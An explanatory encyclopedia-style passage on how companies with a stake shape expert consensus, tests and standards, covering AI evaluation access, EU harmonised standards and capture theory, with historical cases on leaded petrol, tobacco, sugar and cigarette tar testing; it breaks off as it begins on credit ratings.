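# Industry influence on expert consensus in AI safety evaluation and standards

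## How expert agreement, safety tests and standards are made, and what capture means

Industry influence on expert consensus is the effect that companies with a stake in a scientific or technical question have on the answer that specialists accept. Expert consensus is the position that most qualified people in a field accept, often recorded in a review, a panel report or a technical standard. An interested party is a person or organisation that gains or loses depending on the answer. Cigarette makers were an interested party when doctors asked whether smoking causes lung cancer. Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, are an interested party when the question is whether those models are safe to release.

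Very few legislators, judges or customers can test an AI model themselves, so they rely on evaluations, which are tests or investigations of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Methods that enough specialists trust may become part of a standard. The *General Provisions* of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation define a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use and that nobody is obliged to follow. But governments have found ways to give standards legal weight, so a test designer's choice can matter years later in a dispute with a regulator.

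### One safety claim, from test to law

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a model that ranks job applicants. The developer claims that trivial edits to a CV, such as listing the same hobbies in a different order, do not change a candidate's rank.

Before this claim can be tested, someone has to decide which CVs to use, which edits to make and how many repeat runs to do. Many models give different outputs to the same input on different runs, as Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), so the tester must also decide how much variation is acceptable. Small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance. A developer that picks the CVs can therefore, in good faith or not, pick a set on which its model looks steady.

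Testers also need access to the model, and developers decide who gets it and in what form, according to the research that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews. Black-box access, where the tester sends inputs and reads outputs without seeing the model's inner workings, is too little for many rigorous audits, and researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers demanding very fast turnarounds from outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks, so the CV ranker on sale in December may differ from the one tested in June.

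The tester then interprets the results. Suppose 4 per cent of the edited CVs move a candidate by more than five places. The same result is a pass if the tester tolerates 5 per cent, but a failure if the tester tolerates 3 per cent.

The developer can also influence the evidence at publication, by releasing the whole result, a summary or nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model, often omit details of method and vary widely in how they describe outsiders' role. Publicising only the genuine results that suit one's case is called selective sharing. If five laboratories tested the CV ranker, for example, the developer could publicise only the three flattering results without saying anything false.

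A panel of experts may then read the published results and write down what they agree on. The EU has such a panel for AI, the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts support enforcement of the AI Act, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A panel without its own access to the model can consider only the evidence it receives, so anything left out of the published results is also missing from the consensus, even if no panel member does anything wrong.

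A standards committee then decides which test method, if any, to include in a standard. An interested party can try to influence that decision by sending staff, supplying the first draft or dragging out the discussion. Delay alone is weak evidence of such influence, because people can also disagree for a long time in good faith. In 2024 the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, reported that difficulty agreeing on the scope of AI standards had often caused delays.

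### Who does the testing

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies evaluations by how independent the evaluator is of the developer. In a first-party evaluation, the model is tested by the developer's own staff, who know it best but answer to managers who may want to release it. Second-party evaluators are contractors, who bring outside skill but may hope for another contract. The paper reserves "third-party" for evaluators who are independent of the developer, and who may therefore have access only to the public version of the model.

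The term "third-party" is commonly used more loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing developers, have assessed each other's models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this exercise among recent advances in third-party assessment. In this wider sense, a third-party evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that assesses its models or safety practices, paid or unpaid, and it may or may not be independent. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers typically either invite outside evaluators or commission and pay them, and that the developer controls the terms either way. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, which are third-party evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. This should ease the access problem, but it also puts the evaluators in daily contact with the people they are judging.

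*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that an organisation that sells services to developers should not later audit them. Most rules do not raise this problem because they do not provide for an independent third-party assessor. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offered a choice and are counted in both groups.

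### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The European Union has the most explicit process for making standards. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards organisations, naming the legal requirements it wants standards to cover. A standard they adopt in response is called a harmonised standard. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that over 1,000 experts contribute, in five working groups. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. An annex maps the draft's clauses to provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. National standards bodies then comment and vote. Finally, the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it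 in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

Bisconti and Galisai stress that the legal effect comes from the citation, not from the standard itself. Once the reference is published, Article 40 of the AI Act requires authorities to presume that a system conforming to the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that something is wrong. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to produce its own proof that it complies with the law. A loose clause therefore helps every company that relies on it until somebody rebuts the presumption or amends the text.

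The first AI standard to complete the route was EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a company organises and checks its own work. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect. The law firm Arthur Cox, in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026), notes that the presumption extends to Article 17 of the Act, which deals with quality management. The developer of the CV ranker can therefore use EN 18286 to show that its procedures are in order, but not that the rankings are steady, because robustness is a separate item on the Commission's list of requested standards. Somebody else still has to choose between a pass mark of 3 and 5 per cent, since a general AI standard, Bisconti and Galisai argue, can prescribe families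 of tests but cannot set a pass mark that makes sense in every sector.

A standards committee that runs late can also delay a legal duty, whatever the reason. Recruitment tools fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to December 2027 (August 2028 for AI inside regulated products), partly to allow time for harmonised standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The Commission can get around a late standard by adopting its own common specifications under *Article 41* of the Act, which carry the same presumption of conformity.

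As of May 2026, the standards in preparation dealt with high-risk systems. Tests for the most serious risks of general-purpose models, such as help with cyber-attacks, fell under a voluntary code of practice for developers. The code helps developers comply, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The membership of these committees is already contentious. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports a worry that JTC 21's standards will serve large companies better than citizens or small firms. However, the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed for more openness about how the standards are drafted, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

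### What counts as capture

It would be easy to look at all these openings and conclude that industry has captured the process. That conclusion needs more than openings.

In 1971, the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture, in which established firms seek strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep newcomers out. Daniel Carpenter later widened the idea to include rules too weak to protect the public, and Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review treated industry influence on the policy process as essential to any version of capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts a broader definition from Carpenter, Dal Bó and Wren-Lewis. Under this definition, the policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through a particular mechanism. This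 excludes bad policies that industry did not influence and good policies that resulted from heavy lobbying.

Suppose the developer's engineers persuade a standards committee to raise the draft's limit on unstable rankings from 3 per cent to 5. They have influenced the standard, but this is capture only if laboratories can reliably measure the difference and the looser limit lets through tools that cause people to lose out on jobs. If no laboratory can measure the difference reliably, the engineers have saved the committee from a useless clause. The committee's attendance list can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

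Wei and colleagues wrote their test for capture to apply to government policy. They treat influence on academics, auditors and standards bodies as indirect capture, which counts only if it goes on to affect policy. The idea applies just as well to a test result or standard itself, which is captured when an interested party's influence turns it away from the public interest and towards that party's own. The public interest is hard to define, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A test result is easier to judge than a policy, because one can ask what a competent tester with full access and no stake in the result would have found, and sometimes another laboratory can find out.

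A conflict of interest is weaker than capture. It is a tie that gives a judge a reason to favour one answer, whether or not it changes the judgement. For example, Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the results are and how people interpret them. They also work for evaluation organisations, which would probably gain if governments took testing out of developers' hands. Their claim should therefore be checked, but the conflict is no reason to discard it. A developer's own document supports their claim about who tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework of the time, under which the company would work with outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only when they were available and the work was feasible.

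Excluding interested parties would not help either, because developers have the fullest information about what their models can do, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They credit ExxonMobil's researchers with projecting global warming at 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. A panel would have lost good evidence by excluding the company's scientists, but it would have been misled if it had trusted the company's public statements. They conclude that governments should use industry's expertise and have third parties verify its claims.

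### Three channels, and what evidence can reveal about them

Interested parties influence expert consensus through three main channels. One is institutional control, where they run, or hold a strong position in, the body that does the research or writes the rules. For example, a developer has this kind of influence when its employee chairs the committee drafting the standard for its product, even if no money changes hands.

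Companies can also influence experts through funding. Tobacco companies supported research organisations that would call for more studies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, this gave the public an impression of scientific controversy when the evidence against smoking was already strong. The example suggests that a company that pays for a whole institute may also end up controlling it.

The third is contested expert identity, a dispute over who counts as a qualified and independent expert. Wei and colleagues describe a policymaker who adopts a witness's views because of the witness's status as a technical expert. People accepted as experts therefore have a large advantage in policy arguments. Kalkar and colleagues report that under a bill California passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate verification organisations that can demonstrate expertise and independence, though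 developers don't have to hire one. The agency will eventually have to settle disputes over, for example, whether a firm staffed mostly by former developer employees is independent.

No single kind of evidence establishes both halves of the capture test in every setting. Company archives come closest, because internal letters can reveal what executives knew and what they wanted to achieve. Official inquiries can obtain similar evidence by compelling testimony. But courts and inquiries usually gather this evidence after something has gone badly wrong, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. Mathematical models can show that, under certain assumptions, a funder could mislead a field of entirely honest researchers, but they cannot show whether any funder has done so.

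Statistical comparisons measure the funding effect, the difference in results or conclusions between industry-funded studies and other studies of the same question. This difference may come from slanted analysis, or from companies paying mainly for studies they expected to favor them. Experiments can separate these causes because researchers assign the payments or gifts at random, but the findings hold for the setting studied and may not apply to a negotiation between an AI developer and its evaluator.

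Contracts, benchmark ownership and committee lists are firm evidence of who had the power to shape a result, but they rarely show whether anyone used it. Interviews can uncover informal dealings that were never written down, and Wei and colleagues chose them because most information about industry influence is not public. However, they conducted only 17 interviews, in early 2024, partly with people who were convenient to reach, and none with anyone they knew to be working for a developer of general-purpose models. A sample like that can identify mechanisms worth investigating, but it cannot measure how often they succeed.

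## Company archives: how industries shaped research on tobacco, sugar and lead

Historians have used company letters, minutes and planning papers to study how the leaded petrol, cigarette and sugar industries tried to influence research. The three industries had very different degrees of success. American scientists largely accepted the lead industry's account of its product for about forty years. Cigarette makers failed to stop doctors agreeing that smoking causes lung cancer, but they delayed government action. Whether sugar industry money changed any scientist's mind is still disputed.

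### Leaded petrol: one laboratory supplies the evidence

In the early 1920s General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Workers at the plants that made the additive soon fell ill. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 workers who became psychotic. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and that month the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether leaded petrol was dangerous to the public.

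Doctors from Yale, Harvard and Columbia warned about the lead in exhaust fumes but had little data to support the warning. Nriagu explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (1998) that most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from government studies the companies had sponsored. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate the plants, then told the critics that the industry would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show it was an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion.

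The value of this offer depended on who would look for the hazard. The conference asked for a publicly funded investigation, and in January 1926 a committee of experts reported that it saw no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. The committee also warned that longer and wider use might cause slow poisoning and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service would not pay for this and accepted Kehoe's advice that the industry should fund further studies. Sales resumed in June. After that, critics had to prove that leaded petrol was harmful, while the industry controlled most of the research that could have provided the evidence.

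The industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati and financed most of his research. It also paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year that came from the university. He was medical director of Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on leaded petrol. Needleman writes that for the next fifty years almost all the money for lead research came from industry, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Kehoe saw nothing to hide in this and told the university's president that his laboratory was the only source of new information on health standards for lead. He also became president of the American Industrial Hygiene Association, which gave him the standing of an independent expert as well as the money and the laboratory.

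Kehoe's central claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with workers at the same plant who did not. The second group also had lead in their blood, and he concluded that everybody does. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and again found lead. But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. When the comparison group has also been exposed, the exposure looks harmless because the groups differ less. Kehoe's chemicals, instruments and laboratory air also contained lead, which raised every reading and made the differences even harder to detect.

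He then held that infants and very young children did not develop lead poisoning if their blood contained less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, and he put the safe concentration in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. City air in the 1960s contained a little over 1 microgram per cubic metre, so it was safe by his standard.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. He kept finding more lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, where staff wore gowns and masks. Kehoe had studied factory workers and villagers, but Patterson measured tuna from the deep Pacific, mummies from before the Iron Age and layers of Greenland ice. He estimated that Americans carried about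 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. He also estimated that natural air held 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, which put city air at about 2,000 times the natural level and Kehoe's safe limit at 200,000 times. Patterson argued that Kehoe had shown lead to be typical and wrongly concluded that it was natural.

The test for a captured result is to ask what a competent person with no stake in the answer would have found. Patterson's work comes close to showing this, although he had a large contract with the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry body. But his samples and clean laboratory did not depend on Kehoe's, so he did not inherit Kehoe's error.

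The lead industry's scientists responded by questioning Patterson's qualifications. When he submitted his 1965 article, the journal asked Kehoe to review it, and Kehoe recommended publication so that readers could see how "woefully ignorant" of the field Patterson was. According to Needleman, visitors from Ethyl Corporation offered Patterson research money in return for helpful results. He refused, and afterwards lost his contracts with the Petroleum Institute and the Public Health Service. This looks like retaliation, but the evidence Needleman cites is a 1992 letter from Patterson, not the funders' own files.

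Both men testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased, despite the growth in traffic. His laboratory had taken more of its early samples near factories, which may alone have created the downward trend. Patterson pointed out that a separate monitoring network had recorded a rise in the same city. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether other doctors shared his confidence that low doses were harmless, Kehoe replied, "I don't think that many people would be as certain as I am." By then the Surgeon General had told the subcommittee that low doses might harm children and pregnant women.

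An expert panel continued to reflect the industry's position for a little longer. In 1970 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to assess lead in air. The Council made Kehoe a consultant but passed over Patterson and three other scientists who had done important work on lead and thought it dangerous. Needleman adds that no committee member had worked on airborne lead. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the EPA declined to base its own health assessment on the panel's 1972 report because several contributors had ties to oil and lead companies. The lead industry still used the report in its publicity.

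Of the three industries, lead offers the clearest example of a captured consensus. This holds even if Kehoe never lied or made up a reading, and he may well have believed what he said. His mistakes lasted because almost nobody else had the money to check them, an arrangement he and the industry had argued for in 1926. Meanwhile, American consumption of leaded petrol grew, and by the early 1970s more than 270,000 tons of lead a year went into the fuel.

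Industry money does not explain all of the delay. Few laboratories anywhere could measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, so a field with more varied funding might also have taken decades to find the error. But it might have been more cautious in the meantime. *Round and Round It Goes* points out that by 1934 nine countries had decided to ban or restrict leaded paint based on the existing medical literature, which consisted mostly of case reports.

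Patterson was only partly responsible for the removal of lead from petrol. From 1975 new American cars needed catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* says this is why refiners removed lead. That goes too far, since the EPA was also regulating lead on health grounds, but the need to protect converters does mean that the scientific argument and the end of leaded petrol had partly separate causes.

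### Cigarettes: doctors agree, governments wait

The cigarette makers started from a weaker position than the lead industry because they did not control the early evidence. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and that an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. The main finding was already in print when the companies organised a joint response.

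The heads of the biggest American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The committee gave grants to researchers and had a board of nine scientists who kept their posts at other institutions, so from outside it looked much like any other funder of medical research. It later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the committee's purpose was to create a scientific controversy, and that the plan relied on giving academics financial ties to the industry.

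A company can create controversy without false results by funding good research into other causes of a disease linked to its product. If a study correctly finds that air pollution harms the lungs, a tobacco company can publicise the finding to make smoking look like one possible cause among several. Such studies are hard to object to individually, because doctors do need to know how air pollution affects health.

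The strategy's main test came in 1962, when Surgeon General Luther Terry set up a committee to review the evidence on smoking. Terry invited the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, to nominate members alongside medical charities and government agencies, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Two industry representatives had also helped write the selection criteria, Shopland, an editor of many later Surgeon General's reports, told the Cancer History Project. The committee asked all the major manufacturers for evidence and considered their replies.

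Despite this, the committee concluded in January 1964 that cigarette smoking causes cancer of the lung and larynx in men, probably causes lung cancer in women, and is the most important cause of chronic bronchitis, according to the CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*.

Part of the explanation is the amount of outside evidence. The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health had more than 7,000 articles to review, far more than one industry could have paid for or kept out of print. The Public Health Service covered the costs, so the committee did not need the industry's money. The committee also controlled its agenda. It writes in *Conduct of the Study* that it first considered covering every relevant aspect of air pollution as well, but decided that this would take too long. Doing so would have meant spending years on a question that suited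 the cigarette makers.

The choice of members probably mattered too. Terry accepted only people who had never taken a public position on tobacco. This excluded some of the most knowledgeable people on both sides, but it left the companies with little ground for calling the ten members biased. The lead panel of 1970 had no such rule. According to Needleman, it left out scientists who were worried about lead but included the industry's leading expert as a consultant.

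The tobacco industry did not capture the consensus on lung cancer, but it kept up the appearance of doubt long afterwards. The Council for Tobacco Research closed only when a legal settlement dissolved it and two other industry research bodies in 1998, 34 years after the Surgeon General's report. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* says that an American court barred the companies from rebuilding these bodies in 2006, and that the industry's disinformation significantly delayed action against smoking. Nobody can say exactly how long the delay was, because smoking was also popular, addictive and profitable, and governments might have moved slowly even without the industry's disinformation.

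### Hidden consultants on second-hand smoke

The tobacco companies also tried to shape research on second-hand smoke. The science was newer, and the stakes were arguably higher because a waiter in a smoky restaurant has not accepted the risk in the way a smoker can be said to have. The companies relied less than before on a research body with "tobacco" in its name and more on individuals with no visible connection to them.

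According to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a history of Philip Morris's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, the company planned regional teams of "independent" experts (the history's quotation marks) to review the scientific literature under the supervision of a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes one such programme, in which tobacco companies recruited researchers in Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines and paid them through Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm. The companies encouraged these consultants to seek research work from governments to make the group more credible. One of the funded researchers listed in the review was a director in the Philippine health ministry.

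The consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990, and the companies gave them more publicity through newspaper columns and media tours. The companies wanted to make second-hand smoke seem minor next to outdoor pollution, and to promote ventilation, which does not work, as an alternative to smoking bans.

The scheme depended partly on funding, but it deceived readers by making the experts appear independent. Readers discount what a cigarette company says about smoke, but they are less likely to discount an occupational health specialist who also advises the government, unless they know who pays him. Disclosure would have been a good remedy for hidden consultants, because the scheme would have lost most of its value if each one had named his funder. It would not have remedied the lead industry's monopoly on data, since Kehoe worked openly for the industry and people believed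 him anyway.

In the United States, the companies mainly gained time. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how political and administrative tactics, which Philip Morris called "sand in the gears", delayed the EPA's risk assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. The EPA never published a technical compendium on the subject. The two-and-a-half-year figure is a better estimate of delay than any for lung cancer, because it concerns one document at one agency. However, it comes from a participant. Glantz had published his own research on second-hand smoke in 1991, and the 2009 article describes how the industry tried to limit the damage.

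### Sugar: a payment to people who already agreed

The sugar industry is the hardest of the three to judge. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, sponsored a review of the research on diet and heart disease by the Harvard nutritionists McGandy, Hegsted and Stare. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in two parts in 1967 without disclosing the foundation's funding. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz reconstructed the arrangement from the foundation's internal papers in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016). They found that the review singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar.

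Newspapers reported this as a scandal. The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) replied in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* that the critics had misread the order of events. According to *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a Columbia University press release republished by Oppenheimer's university, CUNY SPH, Hegsted's team had just finished a study, paid for by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The findings dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry heard of them only after the study was finished, and then offered money for a review. Food companies routinely funded nutrition research at the time, including work by scientists who blamed sugar, and journals did not require authors to disclose the funding.

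The argument continued in the letters pages of *Science*. In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and colleagues (2018) maintained that the Harvard reviewers had applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar, regardless of their prior beliefs. They also denied having concluded that the review meaningfully changed the course of science or policy. Johns and Oppenheimer replied that the same researchers had made much stronger claims to journalists, including that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They added that nobody had shown that the review would have been different without the industry's money.

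Johns and Oppenheimer are more convincing on that last point. The Harvard team had recently disappointed one food industry, so it is hard to argue that another bought its opinion. The double standard may be real, but people who have spent years on one theory often judge its rivals harshly without being paid to. The timing also weakens the larger claim that sugar money gave America its low-fat diet. The American Heart Association had told the public to limit saturated fat before the review appeared, and few experts then held sugar responsible for heart disease. The claim still circulates. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of diet and heart disease, mentions the historians' objection but still attributes skewed dietary guidelines to the industry's work with the Harvard scientists.

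The foundation could influence what readers saw without changing the authors' minds. It could look for respected scientists who already held a convenient view and pay them to set it out at length in a leading journal. Every sentence of such a review may be sincere, but readers still get a fuller statement of one side than they otherwise would have. How much this mattered in 1967 depends on two things the published exchange doesn't show: whether the Harvard team would have written the review anyway, and whether supporters of the sugar theory could have found a sponsor for their own.

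The relationship was also older than the 1967 review. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that Stare and Ancel Keys, a prominent advocate of the fat theory, both first received sugar industry money in 1944, in connection with a project on tooth decay. The article is very hostile to the industry, and a grant for dental research is weak evidence of what a researcher will conclude about heart disease. But the earlier funding makes it less likely that the foundation chose Stare's department purely because of Hegsted's latest results.

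A later episode is more damaging. According to Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (2017), the foundation sponsored rodent experiments whose preliminary data linked sugar to raised blood fats and cancer. The foundation then ended the funding in the 1970s and did not disclose the data. The sponsor, not the scientists, decided what other researchers would see. The norms of the period are a weaker defence of this than of the review, and Johns and Oppenheimer do not offer that defence in their letter. Publishing preliminary animal data might not have changed expert opinion much, but other laboratories could have followed it up.

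The sugar industry used funding in the 1960s and control over unpublished results in the 1970s. There is good evidence that it tried to influence what scientists thought about heart disease, but not that it captured the consensus, which already favoured the industry when it began paying for heart research.

### Which papers survive

Outsiders could have suspected some of this from the companies' behaviour, but could hardly have proved it without archives. For example, a planning document written for a British-based tobacco company in 1989 shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments were ineffective. They promoted the agreements to head off binding rules and gain access to officials, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

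Historians cannot choose which company archives they read. Tobacco papers reached the public through whistleblowers and lawsuits, and the first academic research based on them appeared in 1995, four decades after the founding of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. People sue when a product has hurt them, so a company that paid for honest research on a harmless product has little reason to fear a court order for its files, and historians have little reason to ask for them. Anyone who used these cases to estimate how often industry funding corrupts science would get a figure that is much too high.

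The sugar papers came to light differently, but they are no more representative. Roger Adams, a chemist at the University of Illinois, sat on the foundation's scientific advisory board until his death in 1971 and left his papers to the university's archive, where Kearns found them through a Google search in 2010. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) draws on 319 of his documents, 1,551 pages in all, to study the industry's part in a federal programme on tooth decay. The collection covers only what one adviser to one trade body received and kept. Johns and Oppenheimer object that it offers only a "narrow window" and would have to be compared with the records of other companies, charities and governments. If a dairy board member had kept similar files, the history of the fat theory might look quite different.

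Archives can also understate misconduct. Companies that expect lawsuits learn to write less down, or to work through law firms, as the tobacco companies did when they paid their consultants in Asia. The absence of incriminating papers is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, especially in a young industry that has not yet faced much litigation.

A memo can prove that a public relations adviser wanted to create doubt, but not that he succeeded, and he had every reason to tell his client that he had. The tobacco industry's plans were as determined as any on record, yet the 1964 committee still found against it. To measure effects, a historian needs something outside the company's files, such as a published consensus, a dated decision by a regulator or a rival measurement. Lead is the most convincing of these cases because Patterson's measurements show how far wrong the accepted answer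 was, even though much of the evidence comes from Senate testimony, conference proceedings and Kehoe's own boasts about his laboratory.

The people who do this research have commitments of their own. Glantz co-wrote the work on second-hand smoke and all of Kearns's papers on sugar, and tobacco companies attacked him during part of his career. Needleman studied the effects of lead on children and corresponded with Patterson. Their documents are real and other historians can check them, as Johns and Oppenheimer did with sugar, but scholars who search an archive for misconduct tend to notice the letters that show it.

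## Official inquiries: tests and certificates shaped by the companies they judged

A company can influence a single test or certificate more easily than a whole field of research. Cigarette makers could not stop doctors agreeing about lung cancer, but they largely wrote the method that governments used to measure tar. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the American government. These are closer precedents for AI evaluation than the research on lead or sugar, because outsiders relied on a measurement, rating or certificate that the companies had helped to produce.

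Official inquiries uncovered much of the evidence on ratings and aircraft, while the evidence on cigarettes comes mainly from company files.

### The machine that measured tar

A smoking machine draws on a cigarette in puffs of fixed size and timing and traps the smoke particles on a filter pad. The laboratory weighs the particles and subtracts the water and nicotine to get the tar. Under the method of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the machine takes one 35-millilitre, two-second puff every minute, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco on the Tar, Nicotine*.

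Manufacturers can lower the machine's reading by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in fresh air that dilutes every puff. But a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes, and a smoker who gets too little nicotine can take bigger or more frequent puffs. *Characteristic Human Individual Puffing Profiles Can Generate More TNCO than ISO* reports that a machine programmed to copy how Marlboro smokers puffed over 36 hours could produce at least twice as much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide as one using the ISO settings. A stricter Canadian method takes 55-millilitre puffs twice a minute with the holes blocked, which draws about three times as much smoke per minute as the ISO settings do.

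The most extreme design was Barclay, a cigarette that British American Tobacco sold in the 1980s. Its filter let in air through four channels around the edge, and smokers could hardly avoid blocking some of them with their lips. The company advertised 1 milligram of tar, but the reading was 5 milligrams with the channels blocked. Its competitor Philip Morris complained that the standard test did not suit such a filter. British American Tobacco replied that Barclay should not be singled out, because all ventilated cigarettes deliver more to people than to machines. The two companies argued at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988, then agreed to support a new test for channelled filters. It would leave the readings of ordinary ventilated cigarettes unchanged, although those readings also understated what smokers received.

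The companies could settle this among themselves because their own experts dominated Technical Committee 126, the ISO committee responsible for the method. The committee got its science from CORESTA, a research body whose members came mostly from the tobacco industry. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee told a manager that the industry controlled CORESTA entirely and made up about 80 per cent of the ISO committee. He wrote that the best approach was to do all the technical work at CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it. Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven said they represented a national standards body, not counting two from the secretariat. One of the committee's chairmen had worked for Imperial Tobacco and had invented a type of ventilated filter. When government laboratories asked for a say in 1996, CORESTA's scientists proposed letting them help validate a test for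 roll-your-own cigarettes after CORESTA had settled the method.

Control of the test method became more valuable when lawmakers began to base limits on its readings. In 1990 the European Community limited tar to 15 milligrams per cigarette. Manuel Bourlas, a manager at Philip Morris, explained in a 1993 memo that the company had anticipated the limit in 1988 and formed a team to harmonise tests across 23 countries. The new ISO method lowered readings by about 1 milligram. This brought European Marlboros from about 15.5 milligrams to 14.5, below the limit, although "no product change ever took place".

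Harmonising the tests also had a legitimate purpose, because differences between national methods had changed tar readings by about 10 per cent. Others besides the industry contributed to the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission introduced the first standard machine test in 1966 to rank cigarettes, and made clear that it did not measure what any human smoker inhaled. European lawmakers nevertheless treated the readings as a measure of health protection, and health organisations mostly stayed away from ISO.

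The Bourlas memo satisfies both parts of the capture test unusually well. The company worked to change the method because a limit was coming, and the new method let an unchanged cigarette meet the limit. The single milligram probably did less harm than the labels "light" and "mild", which companies justified with machine readings and which falsely suggested a health benefit. A developer can similarly tune a model to score well on a benchmark without making it safer to use.

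### When the borrower pays for the rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and triple-A is the best grade. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Under this issuer-pays model, an agency that gives a disappointing rating risks losing a customer to a competitor.

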